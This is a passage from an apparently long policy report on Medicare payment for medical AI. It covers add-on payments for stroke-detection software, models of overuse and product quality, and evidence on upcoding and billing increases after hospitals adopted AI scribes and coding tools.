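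In September 2020 CMS granted the first NTAP for AI software to Viz LVO, made by Viz.ai. The software examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts the hospital's stroke team when it detects a probable blockage in a large artery. The maximum payment was $1,040 per use, which is 65 percent of an implied technology cost of $1,600. The table applies the formula to a stroke admission with a hypothetical DRG payment of $15,000.

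| Hospital's cost for the stay | Loss before the add-on | Add-on |
|---|---|---|
| $14,500 | None | $0 |
| $15,800 | $800 | $520 |
| $16,600 | $1,600 | $1,040 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $1,040 |

A company that sells hospitals a yearly subscription has to convert it into a cost per patient before this formula can work, most naturally by dividing the subscription by the expected number of patients. If the subscription is $40,000 and the vendor expects 25 patients a year at each hospital, the cost per case is $1,600. A hospital with 25 stays that earn the maximum gets back $26,000, or 65 percent of what it spent, which is the share CMS set. A large stroke center with 100 such stays collects $104,000 for the same $40,000 subscription. The conversion turns a fixed cost into a payment that rises with use, and a vendor that assumes fewer patients arrives at a higher cost per case. Ridley's *Will Medicare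 reimbursement propel radiology AI market?* reported that Medicare set no annual limit on what a hospital could receive. Viz.ai expected that about half of the Medicare patients whose suspected strokes it analyzed would qualify.

To pass the clinical test, Viz.ai gave CMS evidence of significantly faster treatment and better outcomes for stroke patients, according to the company's announcement, *Viz.ai Granted Medicare New Technology Add-on Payment (NTAP)* (2020). Parikh and Helmchen cite a 45 percent reduction in time to treatment compared with routine practice, and Viz.ai's chief executive, Chris Mansi, told Ridley that the software saved an average of 66 minutes per patient. Neither the announcement nor Ridley's report gives a figure for deaths or disability. Time is a reasonable proxy here because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked, but a hospital whose stroke team already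 responds quickly has less time to save. Mansi also said that each minute of delay costs an insurer about $1,059. At 66 minutes, that would imply a saving of nearly $70,000 per patient, a figure that needs better support than a vendor's statement.

Once CMS had approved the technology, the hospital's payment depended on running the software during an expensive Medicare stay. The payment did not change if the alert came too late to help, if the team already knew what it reported, or if the patient died. Michael Cannavo, an imaging consultant, told Ridley that the payment was "a way for hospitals to make money, plain and simple." The formula can also penalize savings. In the second row of the table, a hospital that saves $100 on the stay by treating the patient faster loses $65 of its add-on. And because the payment belongs to an inpatient stay, a small hospital could not collect it for a patient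 it scanned in its emergency department and sent to a stroke center without admitting her, though such hospitals may need the fast alert most.

Viz.ai's add-on payment was to last three years from the start of fiscal year 2021. In theory, CMS has enough claims by the end of that period to build the technology's cost into its DRG rates. The hospital then gets the same DRG payment whether or not it runs the software, so it no longer earns more for each additional use. The vendor has to persuade hospitals that the product saves money or improves care enough to justify its price. ACR warns that CMS has sometimes cut add-ons steeply even before they expired. The accounts of Viz.ai's payment date from 2020, so they can't show how many hospitals kept the software after the payment ended, or whether temporary payment creates lasting use.

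The add-on payment attracted applicants. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, told Ridley that he expected other makers of brain-scan software to apply. Parikh and Helmchen's 2022 list of eight devices that Medicare paid for includes seven NTAPs, but three of the seven were still only candidates, including two for software that reads brain scans. The makers thought the payment was worth the effort of applying, though their products might have existed without it.

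The program continues under changed rules. Since October 1, 2026, hospitals can collect an NTAP for Aidoc software that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent problems, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The payment is available for three years. The FDA had given the software its "breakthrough" designation, a label for promising devices, in September 2025. Under an alternative route to the NTAP, CMS accepted a special FDA pathway of this kind as a proxy for newness and clinical improvement, so applicants had to prove only that the technology was costly (California Hospital Association, 2026). CMS has repealed that route starting with applications for 2028, when vendors will have to show clinical improvement directly. The American College of Cardiology, which objected to the repeal, describes it in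 *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

### Which algorithms providers bill for

Researchers can count how often providers use an algorithm by searching insurance claims for its code. In the best-known count, published in *NEJM AI* in 2023, Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023. They found that only two kinds of AI, for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims. Hundreds of AI devices were on the market by then.

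*Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* (Abramoff, Dai and Zou, 2024) argues that these data show how much payment matters. In the claims data, use of retinopathy AI turned sharply upward immediately after Medicare began paying for it nationwide. The data came from private insurers, but the paper says that private insurers often follow Medicare. The timing fits the argument, but the data track a single product over time, with no unpaid product for comparison, and a vendor is likely to seek a code just when it expects sales to grow. Abramoff also has a stake because he is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR.

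Claims are a poor test of whether paid codes predict use, because a device without a code can't appear in them. A hospital could run an unbilled triage program on every scan and still file no claims for it. Even for retinopathy software, claims miss a good deal of use. Wu and colleagues' data exclude patients in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and clinics that use the software to raise their quality scores and don't bill for each examination. Abramoff and colleagues say many clinics do this, and one California clinic reported that the quality payment could be up to ten times the fee for each examination. That is one clinic's private remark, but it shows that few claims don't necessarily mean low use or even low payment.

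The other main evidence in their article is the 2023 bankruptcy of Pear Therapeutics, which sold software as treatment. Pear had several regulatory approvals and published evidence that patients improved, and Abramoff and colleagues blame its failure on the lack of payment. Companies fail for many reasons, and one bankruptcy can't show which was responsible. Together with the jump in retinopathy claims, though, Pear's failure makes it plausible that many clinical products need a payer to survive. A billing code alone is not enough, since most AI services with codes had few claims.

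### The argument that payment causes overuse

Parikh and Helmchen accept that payment increases use and worry that it will increase use too much. A scanner is expensive to run, and somebody has to decide to order each scan. An algorithm costs very little to run once more, and a hospital can set it to analyze every image automatically. A fee for each use could therefore produce far more bills than a fee for an ordinary device. Parikh and Helmchen state when this risk arises. Let r be the payment for one use, b the net medical benefit to the patient in dollars, and g the clinician's gain in productivity. Payment may encourage overuse when

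r > b + g

This condition combines two problems, overpayment and harmful use. Suppose an analysis costs 10 cents to run, is worth $5 to the patient and doctor together, and earns a fee of $50. Running it is worthwhile because $5 is more than 10 cents, but the payer loses $45. A lower fee would fix this. Harmful use is more serious. If the algorithm flags a harmless abnormality, the patient may go through further scans, a biopsy and treatment that she never needed. Then b is negative, and the use is wasteful even if the software is free. Parikh and Helmchen raise both concerns, pointing out that fees tend to stay fixed while computing gets cheaper and that overuse of AI could lead to overdiagnosis.

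Their evidence comes from other technologies, such as imaging, where lower fees were associated with less unnecessary use in conditions such as stroke. They concede that it might take years to find out for AI. CMS also acknowledged, in its 2022 physician payment rule, that AI might carry a greater risk of overuse, fraud and waste than most devices. The size of the risk probably depends on what triggers each use. An eye examination needs a patient in a chair and happens about once a year, limits that don't apply to a program that checks every CT scan for one more disease.

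#### When developers can choose the quality

Adida and Dai use a mathematical model to study how payment affects an algorithm's quality, which Parikh and Helmchen take as given. The model covers tools such as ambient scribes and excludes software that influences diagnosis or treatment. A single developer chooses the tool's quality, q, and a price for each use. Developing the tool costs c × q², where c is a constant, so each equal increase in quality costs more than the last. Patients vary in complexity from 0 to 1. A provider decides which patients to use the tool on by weighing the price against the benefit and any reimbursement from the payer.

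One analysis finds that without reimbursement, providers use the algorithm only for complex patients, and the developer, whose sales are limited, chooses a lower quality than would be best for society. A high fee for each use leads providers to use the algorithm for all patients, but the developer lowers its quality to the minimum. A lower fee leads to better quality, though still below what would be best for society, and providers use the algorithm for only some patients.

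A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the tool is worth q dollars to the most complex patient, half that to a patient of complexity 0.5, and nothing to the simplest. The provider cares about the patient's benefit as much as about money, and uses the tool whenever

benefit + fee ≥ price

Development costs 0.005 × q² per patient. The developer picks the quality and price that earn the most profit.

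| Fee for each use | Quality (benefit to the most complex patient) | Developer's price | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $12.50 | 50% |
| $5 | $24 | $14.45 | 60% |
| $10 | As near zero as possible | $10.00 | 100% |
| Best for society | $50 | | 100% |

With a $10 fee, the developer can charge exactly $10, and the provider loses nothing by using the tool on everyone, even if it's useless. The developer's profit is then $10 minus the cost of quality, so improving quality only reduces it. In this example, the developer earns more by making a tool that providers actually want only if the fee is below about $7.40. A modest fee does some good, because the tool reaches more patients at almost the same quality.

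The collapse depends heavily on having a single developer. If a rival offered a better tool at the same $10 price, a provider who cared about patients at all would switch. Providers also lose time correcting a bad scribe's notes, which would limit how far quality could fall. The model is best read as a warning about a generous fee that is the same for good and bad products. Adida and Dai propose tying some of the payment to the tool's quality. They also disagree with Parikh and Helmchen about costs, arguing that generative AI is expensive enough to run that pricing by use is natural, whereas an extra use of older medical AI often costs almost nothing.

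#### When the answer cannot change the treatment

Luan and colleagues study software that advises on treatment. They focus on a 2024 federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, but their result also depends on payment for using AI. In their model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. Before consulting the AI, the doctor assigns probability α to the first treatment being right. The AI then recommends the correct treatment with probability ρ, which is greater than one half but less than 1. Using the AI has a cost.

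Suppose the doctor is 90 percent sure of the first treatment and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the AI recommends the second treatment, Bayes' rule gives the doctor's new confidence in the first:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The doctor should still choose the first treatment whatever the AI recommends, so the consultation has no medical value. The AI can change the choice only when α lies between 1 − ρ and ρ, here between 20 and 80 percent. Outside that range, a doctor who cares only about the patient and has to pay for each use would skip the AI, while a doctor whose fee exceeds the cost would use it anyway.

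The model has two groups of patients, and improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. If the AI is less accurate for that group, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for one of its patients risks liability. Some liability makes the doctor use the AI less for disadvantaged patients, but more liability can reverse this by pushing the developer to improve accuracy for them. Luan and colleagues also consider a government requirement of equal accuracy. The developer may comply mostly by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group while improving it only modestly for the other, which can leave both groups worse off. When payment also rewards AI use, the requirement can increase inappropriate use. The arithmetic above suggests one reason. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the range in which the AI can change the decision shrinks to between 30 and 70 percent, but the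 fee remains the same for every patient.

Like Adida and Dai, Luan and colleagues derive what would happen under their assumptions but don't estimate how often doctors behave this way. Real doctors also know an algorithm's accuracy less exactly than the doctor in the model does. The two models add to Parikh and Helmchen's argument by showing that payment can affect the product as well as the number of uses, and that a rule meant to improve the product may not work as intended if the payment stays the same.

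### Autonomous software and the fee schedule

PHTI argues that fee-for-service fits less well as software does more of the work. Its example is high blood pressure. Without AI, a patient writes down readings at home and brings them to a visit, where the doctor adjusts the medication. The doctor's effort determines how much care patients get, and payment follows that effort reasonably well.

With assistive AI, software monitors the readings and drafts a change of dose, which a clinician has to approve. The clinician's time still limits the number of patients, but each patient takes less of it. Suppose a doctor needs 30 minutes for a visit billed under code 99214. At $135.61 a visit, that's about $271 an hour. If software cuts the visit to 15 minutes and its complexity still justifies the same code, the doctor can bill about $542 an hour. Total spending rises unless Medicare lowers the rate.

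Autonomous AI would read the blood pressure and adjust the medication with little clinician involvement, leaving hardly any visits to count and almost no clinician time to price. A payer could create a code for each use, but it would have to define a use. At a hypothetical $5 per analysis, a program that bills for one analysis a month would earn $60 a year per patient, while one that bills for an analysis every day would earn $1,825, possibly for identical care. PHTI expects new codes for autonomous AI to strengthen the existing incentive toward volume unless payers set a low price and link payment to results. Medicare is trying to link payment to results through ACCESS, its program for chronic conditions.

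PHTI bases its argument on a workshop and the structure of the fee schedule, without spending data. The argument from the fee schedule is convincing as long as rates stay the same. Bettelheim raises the same possibility, that Medicare could keep paying rates based on doctors' labor for services that need much less of it. But CMS can lower rates, and PHTI's workshop participants said that if the rate for AI-enabled care is too low, providers may avoid the technology, shift toward services with higher margins, or offer the AI only to groups of patients for whom it is profitable.

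### The cost of not paying

Parikh and Helmchen consider the simplest defense against overuse, which is to pay nothing extra for AI. A hospital would then buy a program only if it saved money or brought in revenue from other services. Hospitals may be better placed than Medicare to judge whether a product works, and they could negotiate refunds if it didn't. But some benefits never save or earn the hospital money. Software that helps doctors review charts faster may reduce waiting times for patients long before it saves the hospital anything. If Mrs. Dunn's clinic detects retinopathy early, she keeps her sight, and most of the savings go to her insurer.

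Refusing to pay separately for AI also affects which AI hospitals choose. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* points out that without separate payment, a hospital can afford only software that cuts its costs or raises its revenue, and that this may favor software that finds more patients for profitable services of little medical value. The hospital would recover what it spent on a program that identifies candidates for a well-paid procedure, but not on one that helps patients avoid the procedure.

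Many patients go without diabetic eye screening, so underuse is the better-documented problem there. With software that runs automatically on every scan, the greater danger is overuse, though nobody has yet measured it well. A payer that applies one policy to both will probably get at least one wrong.

Much of the money has gone to software that needs no billing code of its own. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, which found that narrow payment policies had held back some promising clinical tools and led health systems to prioritize administrative AI, because its financial benefits are more reliable. Medicare pays nothing for the use of administrative tools such as ambient scribes and coding AI, but they help produce the notes and billing codes that nearly all of a provider's other payments depend on.

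## What upcoding is, and how it differs from fuller documentation

When a hospital installs coding AI and its bills then describe sicker patients, insurers tend to call the change upcoding and vendors tend to call it complete documentation, and either could be right. The hospital may be billing for illnesses its patients don't have, which is false coding. It may be billing for real findings that didn't affect care, which is idle coding. Its doctors may have treated some illnesses for years without recording them in billable terms, in which case the new bills correct old undercoding. Or the patients may be sicker than before.

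Four questions about each added diagnosis help to separate these explanations.

| | Is the condition present by clinical criteria? | Did anyone assess or treat it? | Do the coding rules allow it? | Did anyone know it was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False coding | No, or it is milder than billed | Perhaps, on paper | No | Sometimes, and the answer separates fraud from error |
| Idle coding | Yes | Barely or not at all | Only if the record shows some evaluation, treatment or monitoring | Usually not |
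| Corrected undercoding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing was wrong |
| Real change in patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing was wrong |

Under the official guidelines for diagnosis codes, a coder may report a condition because the doctor stated that the patient has it, without checking the statement against clinical criteria. The coder can therefore accept a diagnosis on a bill even if a second doctor, reading the same chart, would reject it.

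For the second and third questions, hospital staff can use a coding sheet such as *Common MCCs and CCs That Impact DRG Assignment*. (An MCC is a major complication or accompanying illness, and a CC is a lesser one.) To report a secondary diagnosis, the hospital must be able to show that the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic tests, extra nursing or monitoring, or a longer stay. If a doctor orders just one repeat blood test because of a finding, the hospital may generally report that finding, even if the result changed nothing. If nobody did anything about the condition, reporting it breaks the rules and counts as upcoding, even though the patient has it.

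A researcher can't tell from a single chart whether a hospital has corrected its undercoding or its patients have really changed, because the chart would support the codes in either case. The researcher would have to compare years, ideally by mixing charts from before and after the software arrived, removing the dates, and giving them all to the same coders. If the coders find as much illness in the old charts as in the new ones, the hospital used to undercode.

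### What the False Claims Act requires

The main federal law against overbilling the government is the False Claims Act, a civil statute. A person or company breaks it by knowingly presenting a false claim for payment, or by causing someone else to present one. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the payment. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

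"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. In 2023, in a case about the drug prices that the supermarket company SuperValu reported, the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually believed. A company can't escape liability by having its lawyers find a reasonable reading of the rules afterward.

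Much AI-driven coding may fall outside the False Claims Act. Idle coding that meets the reporting rules isn't false. If software proposes a false diagnosis and a doctor signs it in good faith, the claim is false, but honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness don't create liability. Software has no beliefs, so the government would have to show what the people who chose, configured and used it knew. The act covers claims on government money, so other laws govern bills to purely private insurers.

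Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* takes this reasoning too far. The health data company studied six health systems that use ambient scribes and considers fraud an unlikely explanation for their rising visit levels, because it would take "some amount of conspiratorial activity" among vendors or doctors. But recklessness doesn't require a conspiracy. If a hospital's auditors report that half of the software's malnutrition suggestions have no support in the chart, and managers leave the setting alone, the hospital could be liable on its own. A vendor that knowingly tuned its product to add unsupported codes could be liable for causing the hospital's false claims. Providers also generally have 60 days to return an overpayment once they identify it, so an innocent error can become a violation if the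 hospital keeps the money.

Trilliant is right that AI scribes make auditing easier, because they leave a digital record of the visit that auditors can compare with the bill. Logs from coding AI could also show that a doctor approved hundreds of suggestions within a second or two each, which would make it harder for the doctor to claim good faith.

### One low sodium result

Suppose a routine blood test on Mrs. Dunn's first day in the hospital shows a sodium level of 133 millimoles per liter, below the usual lower limit of 135. A medical coding AI finds the result and drafts a diagnosis of "hyponatremia" (low sodium), which her doctor signs on the day she goes home.

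By the usual cutoff she has the condition, though only just. Her diabetes complicates this, because high blood sugar draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium. Doctors commonly correct for the effect by adding about 1.6 to the sodium for every 100 milligrams per deciliter of glucose above 100. If her glucose was 300, the corrected figure is

133 + 1.6 × 2 = 136.2

which is normal, and a separate diagnosis of low sodium becomes doubtful.

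If her glucose was normal, the answer depends on what the doctor did. If the doctor noticed the result, stopped a drug that lowers sodium and ordered another test, the hospital should report the diagnosis, and leaving it out would be undercoding. But perhaps nobody acted on the result. Mrs. Dunn received salt water through a drip because she was dehydrated, and had her blood tested every morning like everyone else on the ward. The software can cite the drip as treatment and the tests as monitoring, though nobody ordered either one for her low sodium.

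The official guidelines bar a hospital from coding an abnormal laboratory result unless the doctor indicates that it matters clinically. The doctor's signature appears to meet that requirement, but if nobody reacted to the result, the better reading is that the code is unsupported, because no evaluation took place. An auditor who saw "hyponatremia, monitored, given IV fluids" in a signed note might well accept the code anyway. Proving a violation of the False Claims Act would be even harder, since the doctor signed a statement that was literally true. Mild anemia after childbirth raises the same difficulty.

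Brundage Group's *CC MCC Tip Card* (2026), a reminder sheet of diagnoses that increase payment, lists low sodium as a lesser complication, so the diagnosis is worth money. CMS accepts a listed complication unless the patient's principal diagnosis excludes it. Most exclusions involve closely related conditions, and pneumonia does not exclude low sodium.

Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* reproduces Medicare's final DRG weights for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief* (2026) from WHA, a hospital association, gives that year's base rates as $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, a total of $7,276.76. Multiplying that total by the DRG weight for a pneumonia stay gives the payment before local adjustments.

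| Most serious complication on the chart | Weight | Payment | Gain over the lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6285 | $4,573 | |
| Lesser, such as low sodium | 0.8059 | $5,864 | $1,291 |
| Major, such as severe malnutrition | 1.3144 | $9,565 | $4,991 |

The final base rates since October 2026 total about $7,389, so the gaps remain close to these unless CMS has changed the weights much.

The value of the sodium code also depends on the rest of the bill. On a heart failure stay with no other complication, it would have added $2,059. On a fainting stay, it would have added nothing, because Medicare doesn't divide those stays by severity. It would also add nothing if Mrs. Dunn already had another lesser complication on her chart. A hospital that wanted to maximize revenue would point its software at charts that don't yet have a complication that raises payment, whether or not those patients'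 sodium needs attention.

### What hospitals did before generative AI

In 1981, two years before Medicare began paying by DRG, the physician Donald Simborg used the term "DRG creep" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to name a deliberate and systematic shift in the mix of patients a hospital reports, made to increase its payment. Doctors often have several defensible ways to word the diagnoses on a chart or choose which to list first. The choice may matter little for treatment, but under DRGs it would affect the hospital's income, and Simborg expected hospitals to learn which choices paid best. The article was a warning written before most hospitals had been paid this way, so it can't show how much they later changed.

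Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) measures how hospitals' coding responded to a 1988 change in Medicare's payment rules. Many DRGs came in pairs, and patients qualified for the better-paid group if they had a complication or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age criterion, which moved older patients without complications to the lower-paid group. The patients left in the upper group cost more to treat on average, so its price rose, by much more in some pairs than in others. Hospitals therefore gained more from placing a patient under 70 in the upper group, even though the criteria for those patients had not changed.

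Hospitals shifted patients into the higher-paying group most in the pairs where the price gap had widened most, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. An earlier version of Dafny's paper put the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively, so the change was mostly in how they coded patients. Dafny calls this upcoding, but billing data can't show how many of the added complications were false.

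Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied a different choice, the principal diagnosis. Medicare pays more for "respiratory infections and inflammations," a group that includes aspiration pneumonia, than for simple pneumonia. At the 2026 rates, the difference for a patient with a major complication is about $1,800. From 1989 to 1996, the share of lung infection patients in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Pneumonia is unlikely to have worsened that much more at the converted hospitals. Their new owners may have bought hospitals with unusually poor records and improved the record-keeping, but that would have to explain a very large difference.

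HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) examined Medicare's hospital claims from fiscal years 2014 to 2019. Total stays fell by 5 percent, but stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 percent. By 2019, those highest-severity stays accounted for $54.6 billion of the $109.8 billion that Medicare spent on hospital stays.

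Over the same period, the average stay shortened from 6.9 to 6.4 days at the highest level and from 4.7 to 4.3 at the middle level, while the average for all patients fell only from 5.1 to 4.9. The inspector general inferred that billing had probably changed more than the patients had, and the arithmetic supports this. A stay of five and a half days is longer than the middle-level average but shorter than the highest-level average, so moving that patient from the middle level to the highest lowers both averages without changing the overall one. But the averages would shift in the same way whether the hospital was inventing a complication or reporting one that it used to miss.

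The inspector general also looked for stays that seemed especially vulnerable to upcoding. In 54 percent of stays at the highest level, only one diagnosis qualified the patient for that level. Medicare paid about $10 billion more for these stays than it would have without that diagnosis. Nearly 30 percent of stays at the highest level were more than a fifth shorter than typical for their payment group, and Medicare would have paid $4.9 billion less for them if they had been billed one level lower. Neither sum is an estimate of overpayment, because the rules require only one major complication for the highest level and some sick patients recover quickly.

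The inspector general's staff read no medical records for this analysis. They recommended that CMS review the suspicious stays. CMS disagreed, and the HHS Office of Inspector General still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. According to HFMA (2021), the American Hospital Association objected that the findings ignored increases in the complexity of care.

The same office did read charts for a 2020 audit of severe malnutrition. It checked 200 claims and found 173 incorrect, although nine of the errors did not affect payment. It estimated from this sample that Medicare had overpaid hospitals by $1 billion in two years. The auditors had chosen a diagnosis they already suspected, so its error rate is weak evidence about other codes. But the audit does show that human coders produced false codes on a large scale.

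#### The $14.6 billion estimate

Trilliant cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019. The estimate comes from *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analyzed almost 38 million hospital stays across all types of payers in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. They first estimated how likely a patient was to be billed at the highest severity in an early year, given the patient's age, sex, race, insurance, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital. They then applied those early billing patterns to later patients and compared the predictions with the actual bills.

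Stays at the highest severity rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019. The model predicted 19.4, so the unexplained share of the growth is

(24.2 − 19.4) / (24.2 − 17.2) ≈ 69%

The difference amounts to 6.6 percent of all stays studied, ranging from 3.6 percent in New York to 14.5 percent in Washington. Crespin and colleagues assumed that each extra case had moved up one level. Under that assumption, the extra cases raised the average DRG weight by 1.7 percent. They applied that increase to national spending to get an estimate of $14.6 billion, of which private insurers paid $5.8 billion and Medicare $4.6 billion.

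"Upcoding" in this study means any systematic shift toward recording higher severity, even when the recording is accurate. Under the narrower definition, a bill is upcoded only if the facts or the rules don't support it. By that definition, the $14.6 billion measures a rise in coding intensity, and only an unknown part of it is upcoding. Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, because hospital billing data omit much of what makes a patient sick. They also had to assume that upcoding stayed constant between 2015 and 2016, because of the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes. Their results changed little when they allowed for differences in hospitals' technology and quality, which might have shortened stays for patients who were just as sick.

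Some codes rose too fast for changes in patients' health to be a likely explanation. Among people admitted for heart failure, the share with the code for an acute worsening of chronic diastolic heart failure rose from 2.7 percent in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. Federal guidance in 2017 explained how to specify the type of heart failure, so much of that increase could reflect more precise wording. Among pneumonia stays, the share coded for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0 to 16.7 percent. Deciding whether a short-of-breath patient has respiratory failure often takes judgment, so it is harder to tell whether that increase reflects precision or exaggeration.

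Crespin and colleagues suspect that fraud is a minority of the total. They cite an estimate by Keith Joiner and colleagues that Medicare's error testing detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding under the part of Medicare that covers hospital stays, or about a seventh of the $4.6 billion. But such testing can miss a good deal because it relies on the medical record, and a false diagnosis can pass if somebody has written the record to support it.

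The increase since 2011 came on top of earlier ones. Amanda Cook and Susan Averett estimated that Medicare's introduction of the current severity tiers in 2007 had raised average weights by 3 percent. Crespin and colleagues add that to their own result and arrive at $11.6 billion for Medicare in 2019, close to MedPAC's estimate for the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers recorded.

#### The baseline for judging AI

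Human coders had responded to payment rules for decades, partly by finding real illnesses and partly by billing for ones the charts didn't support. Ordinary software may have helped them. The share of hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 96 percent in 2019. Earlier researchers had linked such records to more recorded diagnoses, but the effect on upcoding is unclear.

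The 6.6 percent in the five-state study is about 0.8 percentage points a year. For simple pneumonia, the unexplained rise was 16.1 points, or about two a year. If a hospital installs coding AI and its share of pneumonia stays at the highest severity rises by two points the following year, that rise may only continue the old trend. To measure what the AI added, researchers would have to compare the hospital with similar ones that didn't install it, and someone would still have to read the charts to find out how many of the extra diagnoses were false.

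## Do AI scribes and coding tools raise billed severity?

Doctors bill more after they start using ambient scribes. In the best study so far, the increase is modest, and about half of it comes from seeing more patients. Hospitals have also reported sicker patients on their bills since scribes and coding AI spread. Nobody has measured how much of either increase comes from inaccurate billing, and for hospitals it isn't clear how much AI caused. The *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, similarly says that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on spending is uncertain. Most of the other evidence comes from insurers, hospitals and vendors, who all have a stake in the answer.

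### Office visits

A scribe can change the price of a visit by adding one line to the note. Suppose Mrs. Dunn, who also takes pills for high blood pressure, comes back about her diabetes, and her doctor renews a prescription. One stable chronic illness is a low-level problem, the prescription counts as moderate risk, and there are no tests to review. The middle of these three ratings is low, so the clinic bills 99213. Before she leaves, the doctor asks whether she is still taking the blood pressure pills, and she says yes. A tired doctor typing from memory would probably leave that out, but the scribe writes "hypertension, stable, continue medication." Two stable chronic illnesses make a moderate problem, so the visit now appears to qualify for 99214, which pays $40.42 more. The added line corrects undercoding if the doctor had looked at her blood pressure and decided that the dose was right,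 but it makes small talk billable if the doctor was only being polite.

Trilliant Health used claims from all types of payers to compare visit levels in 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that use scribes. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. By 2024, one system billed 80 percent of its new-patient visits at those levels.

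Trilliant chose the six systems because they had publicly announced that they were adopting scribes, and it didn't compare them with similar systems that had not. Its earlier research suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway. In physicians' offices generally, the share of visits billed at 99214 rose 6.5 points, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023. That is not far below the smallest increase among the six systems, even though scribes spread widely only toward the end of the period.

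The rules also changed partway through this period. Since January 2021, the level of an office visit has depended on the doctor's decisions or time rather than on how much history and examination the note contains. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) names changes in coding rules as one reason for higher billing, which is a strong objection here. In another Trilliant comparison, starting in 2021, billing still rose for established patients in every broad group of diagnoses. The increase was about 2 points for ear and skin diseases but 16 for a category that includes checkups and screening. Doctors may have needed several years to get used to the new rules, so the later starting date weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

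#### A comparison with doctors who had no scribe

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began offering scribes to its doctors in August 2023, which allowed a better test. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analyzed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors between January 2023 and April 2025. Of those doctors, 698 took up a scribe and 867 did not. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts whatever change happened among doctors without scribes:

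effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

For example, if adopters went from 31 RVUs a week to 34 while non-adopters went from 31 to 32, the estimated effect would be 2 RVUs a week. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had received a scribe. Their billing had moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the assumption.

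Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the comparison predicts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.75. At Medicare's 2025 rates, that is worth $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. UCSF puts the two increases at 5.8 percent and 2.8 percent, so billing per visit rose by about

1.058 / 1.028 − 1 ≈ 2.9%

The split is rough because the number of extra visits could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.56 a week. Holmgren and colleagues measured billing per visit directly and found an increase of 0.04 RVUs, which is what a clinic would gain by moving about one visit in thirty from 99213 to 99214.

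The doctors volunteered to use the scribes, so they may already have been planning to take on more work. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for visit length and for the illnesses on each patient's record over the previous year, which makes it less likely that sicker patients explain the results. But the adjustment could also hide part of the effect. If a scribe adds diagnoses to a patient's chart in March, the patient looks sicker on paper in June, and a more expensive visit then seems normal.

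Payers refused adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. In its summary, UCSF interprets this as a sign that the scribes' notes met payers' standards. The refusal rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a payer usually decides from the bill, without hearing the visit or reading the note. A claim based on Mrs. Dunn's small talk would look the same as one based on a real review of her blood pressure. UCSF has a stake in the question, since it pays for the scribes and collects the added revenue, but Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish upcoding from extra services or more accurate coding.

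#### What vendors report

Vendors and their customers report much larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues, whose study of hospital bills appears below, quote one scribe vendor's claim that its product brings in an additional $13,000 per clinician a year, more than four times the UCSF estimate. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collect other figures. Riverside Health in Virginia saw an 11 percent rise in the RVUs that measure doctors' work, according to Abridge, which supplied its scribe. Riverside also recorded 14 percent more diagnoses per visit that count toward risk scores. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Northwestern Medicine billed more high-level visits, according to a report it produced with Microsoft, its scribe vendor.

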